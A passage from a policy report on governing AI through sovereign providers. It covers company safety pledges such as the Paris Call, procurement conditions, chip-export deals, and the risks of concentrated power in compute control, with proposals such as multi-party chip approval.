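These promises matter for sovereign providers mainly if they cover the models those providers build on. Mistral and OpenAI, which signed the Paris Call, supplied ten of the 36 uses of base models in the consensusdrift count of state-backed projects. Meta and Google, which signed only the accord, supplied another 20. But both texts are about frontier models, and many national projects use older or smaller ones. No Chinese developer signed either text, and in February 70 percent of new adaptations of open models, across all users, had a Chinese base. Nvidia's signature adds little here because the accord's four layers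 apply to training and deploying models, not to selling chips.

The Paris Call includes a few companies that sovereign buyers might choose, such as Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Italy's Domyn. But it gives no dates, and until the repository exists it is hard to tell whether small countries will gain anything from it.

### Conditions on buying and selling

A government can also set conditions as a customer. If a health ministry buys only models that come with a published test report, even a small supplier that falls below legal thresholds has to obtain one. This approach works particularly well with sovereign providers because their own state is often their largest customer. If many governments set the same condition, a developer could satisfy all of them with one report.

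The obstacle is that some steps have to come before others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework that includes a "procurement gate", audits and evaluations of severe risks. It says the plan lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. A ministry can't sensibly insist on an audited model until there are qualified auditors and a standard for them to apply, and most small states have neither.

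Suppliers can attach conditions too. Egan and Heim mention a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the United States should sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. A more generous version would offer partner states assured access to frontier models if they agreed to keep logs, install fixes, report incidents and let outsiders test what they run. In return, the United States would promise not to cut off that access without notice and published reasons, except in a defined emergency. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar, since states that give up nuclear weapons accept inspections and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

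Such a deal could appeal to governments that build their own models mainly because they fear losing access. The Emirati company G42 published a safety framework while it needed American chips, which hints that the deal could work. But the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect immediately, came without an explanation, and applied to allies as well as rivals. A partner would have to believe that the next president wouldn't issue a similar order.

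The obvious way to make the promise credible is to put a copy of the model in the partner's own data centre, beyond the reach of an American order. But the developer then couldn't withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous, whatever the contract said. As a compromise, the developer could guarantee permanent access to older models and only conditional access to the newest ones. A hospital or tax office would lose little under that arrangement, and the developer could still recall the models most likely to be dangerous.

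### Concentrated power, one layer down

The more oversight relies on chips and clouds, the more power it gives to whoever controls them. A country that leaves an American cloud for a national data centre, and then accepts American checks on its chips, still depends on the United States, but through chips instead of the cloud. Nvidia's share of the chip market is above 80 percent, so chip supply may well be more concentrated than the cloud market.

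Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) favour regulating computing power, but in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* they also discuss how governments could abuse that control. They argue that computing power is a good point of control because large amounts of it are easy to detect and measure, sellers can withhold it, and very few companies make the chips. These qualities would also make abuse easier. Officials who decide who may use large amounts of computing power could learn companies' secrets, hold back harmless research, or concentrate economic power in a few hands.

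They first reply that the controls should be narrow. Regulators should leave small-scale computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and restrict access in advance only where the possible harm is too serious to deal with afterwards. They should also revisit the rules as technology changes. This would protect nearly every sovereign developer today, since a threshold set to catch frontier models wouldn't cover A.X K1. It would do less for a country that hopes to reach the frontier, which would come under the controls just as it was about to become independent.

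Sastry and colleagues also want procedural safeguards against officials who misuse their power. The June order illustrates the need for them because it came with no published standard. A government can write such a standard, as the European rules for critical cloud suppliers show. But procedures inside the United States mainly protect people who can use its courts and vote in its elections, which a ministry in Nairobi cannot do.

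A more ambitious idea in the same work is to share control. Chips could be designed so that a very large training run needs digital approval from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. If five states held keys and any three could approve a run, no single state could permit a dangerous project or block a rival's harmless one. Nobody has built this for AI on any scale, and it would not help with models that already exist. The United States would also have to give up a power it now holds alone.

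It would be easier to separate the power to monitor providers from the power to cut them off. Each national regulator could collect records from cloud companies in its own country and share only warnings and summaries with the others, as financial intelligence units do. Washington would receive less information, and receive it later. An unwilling regulator could also withhold warnings about its own country's leading AI provider. But governments would have less reason to stay out of the scheme if their records went to a domestic regulator.

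Control through chips will not last indefinitely, either. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on cloud access would push China to concentrate on its own technology. Every buyer that Washington threatens has the same incentive, including allies such as South Korea and Japan, which already pay companies to design or make AI chips. Current American bills use the chip supply to hold back a rival. If that persuades enough countries to find other suppliers, the United States may have little control over chips by the time it needs that control for safety.
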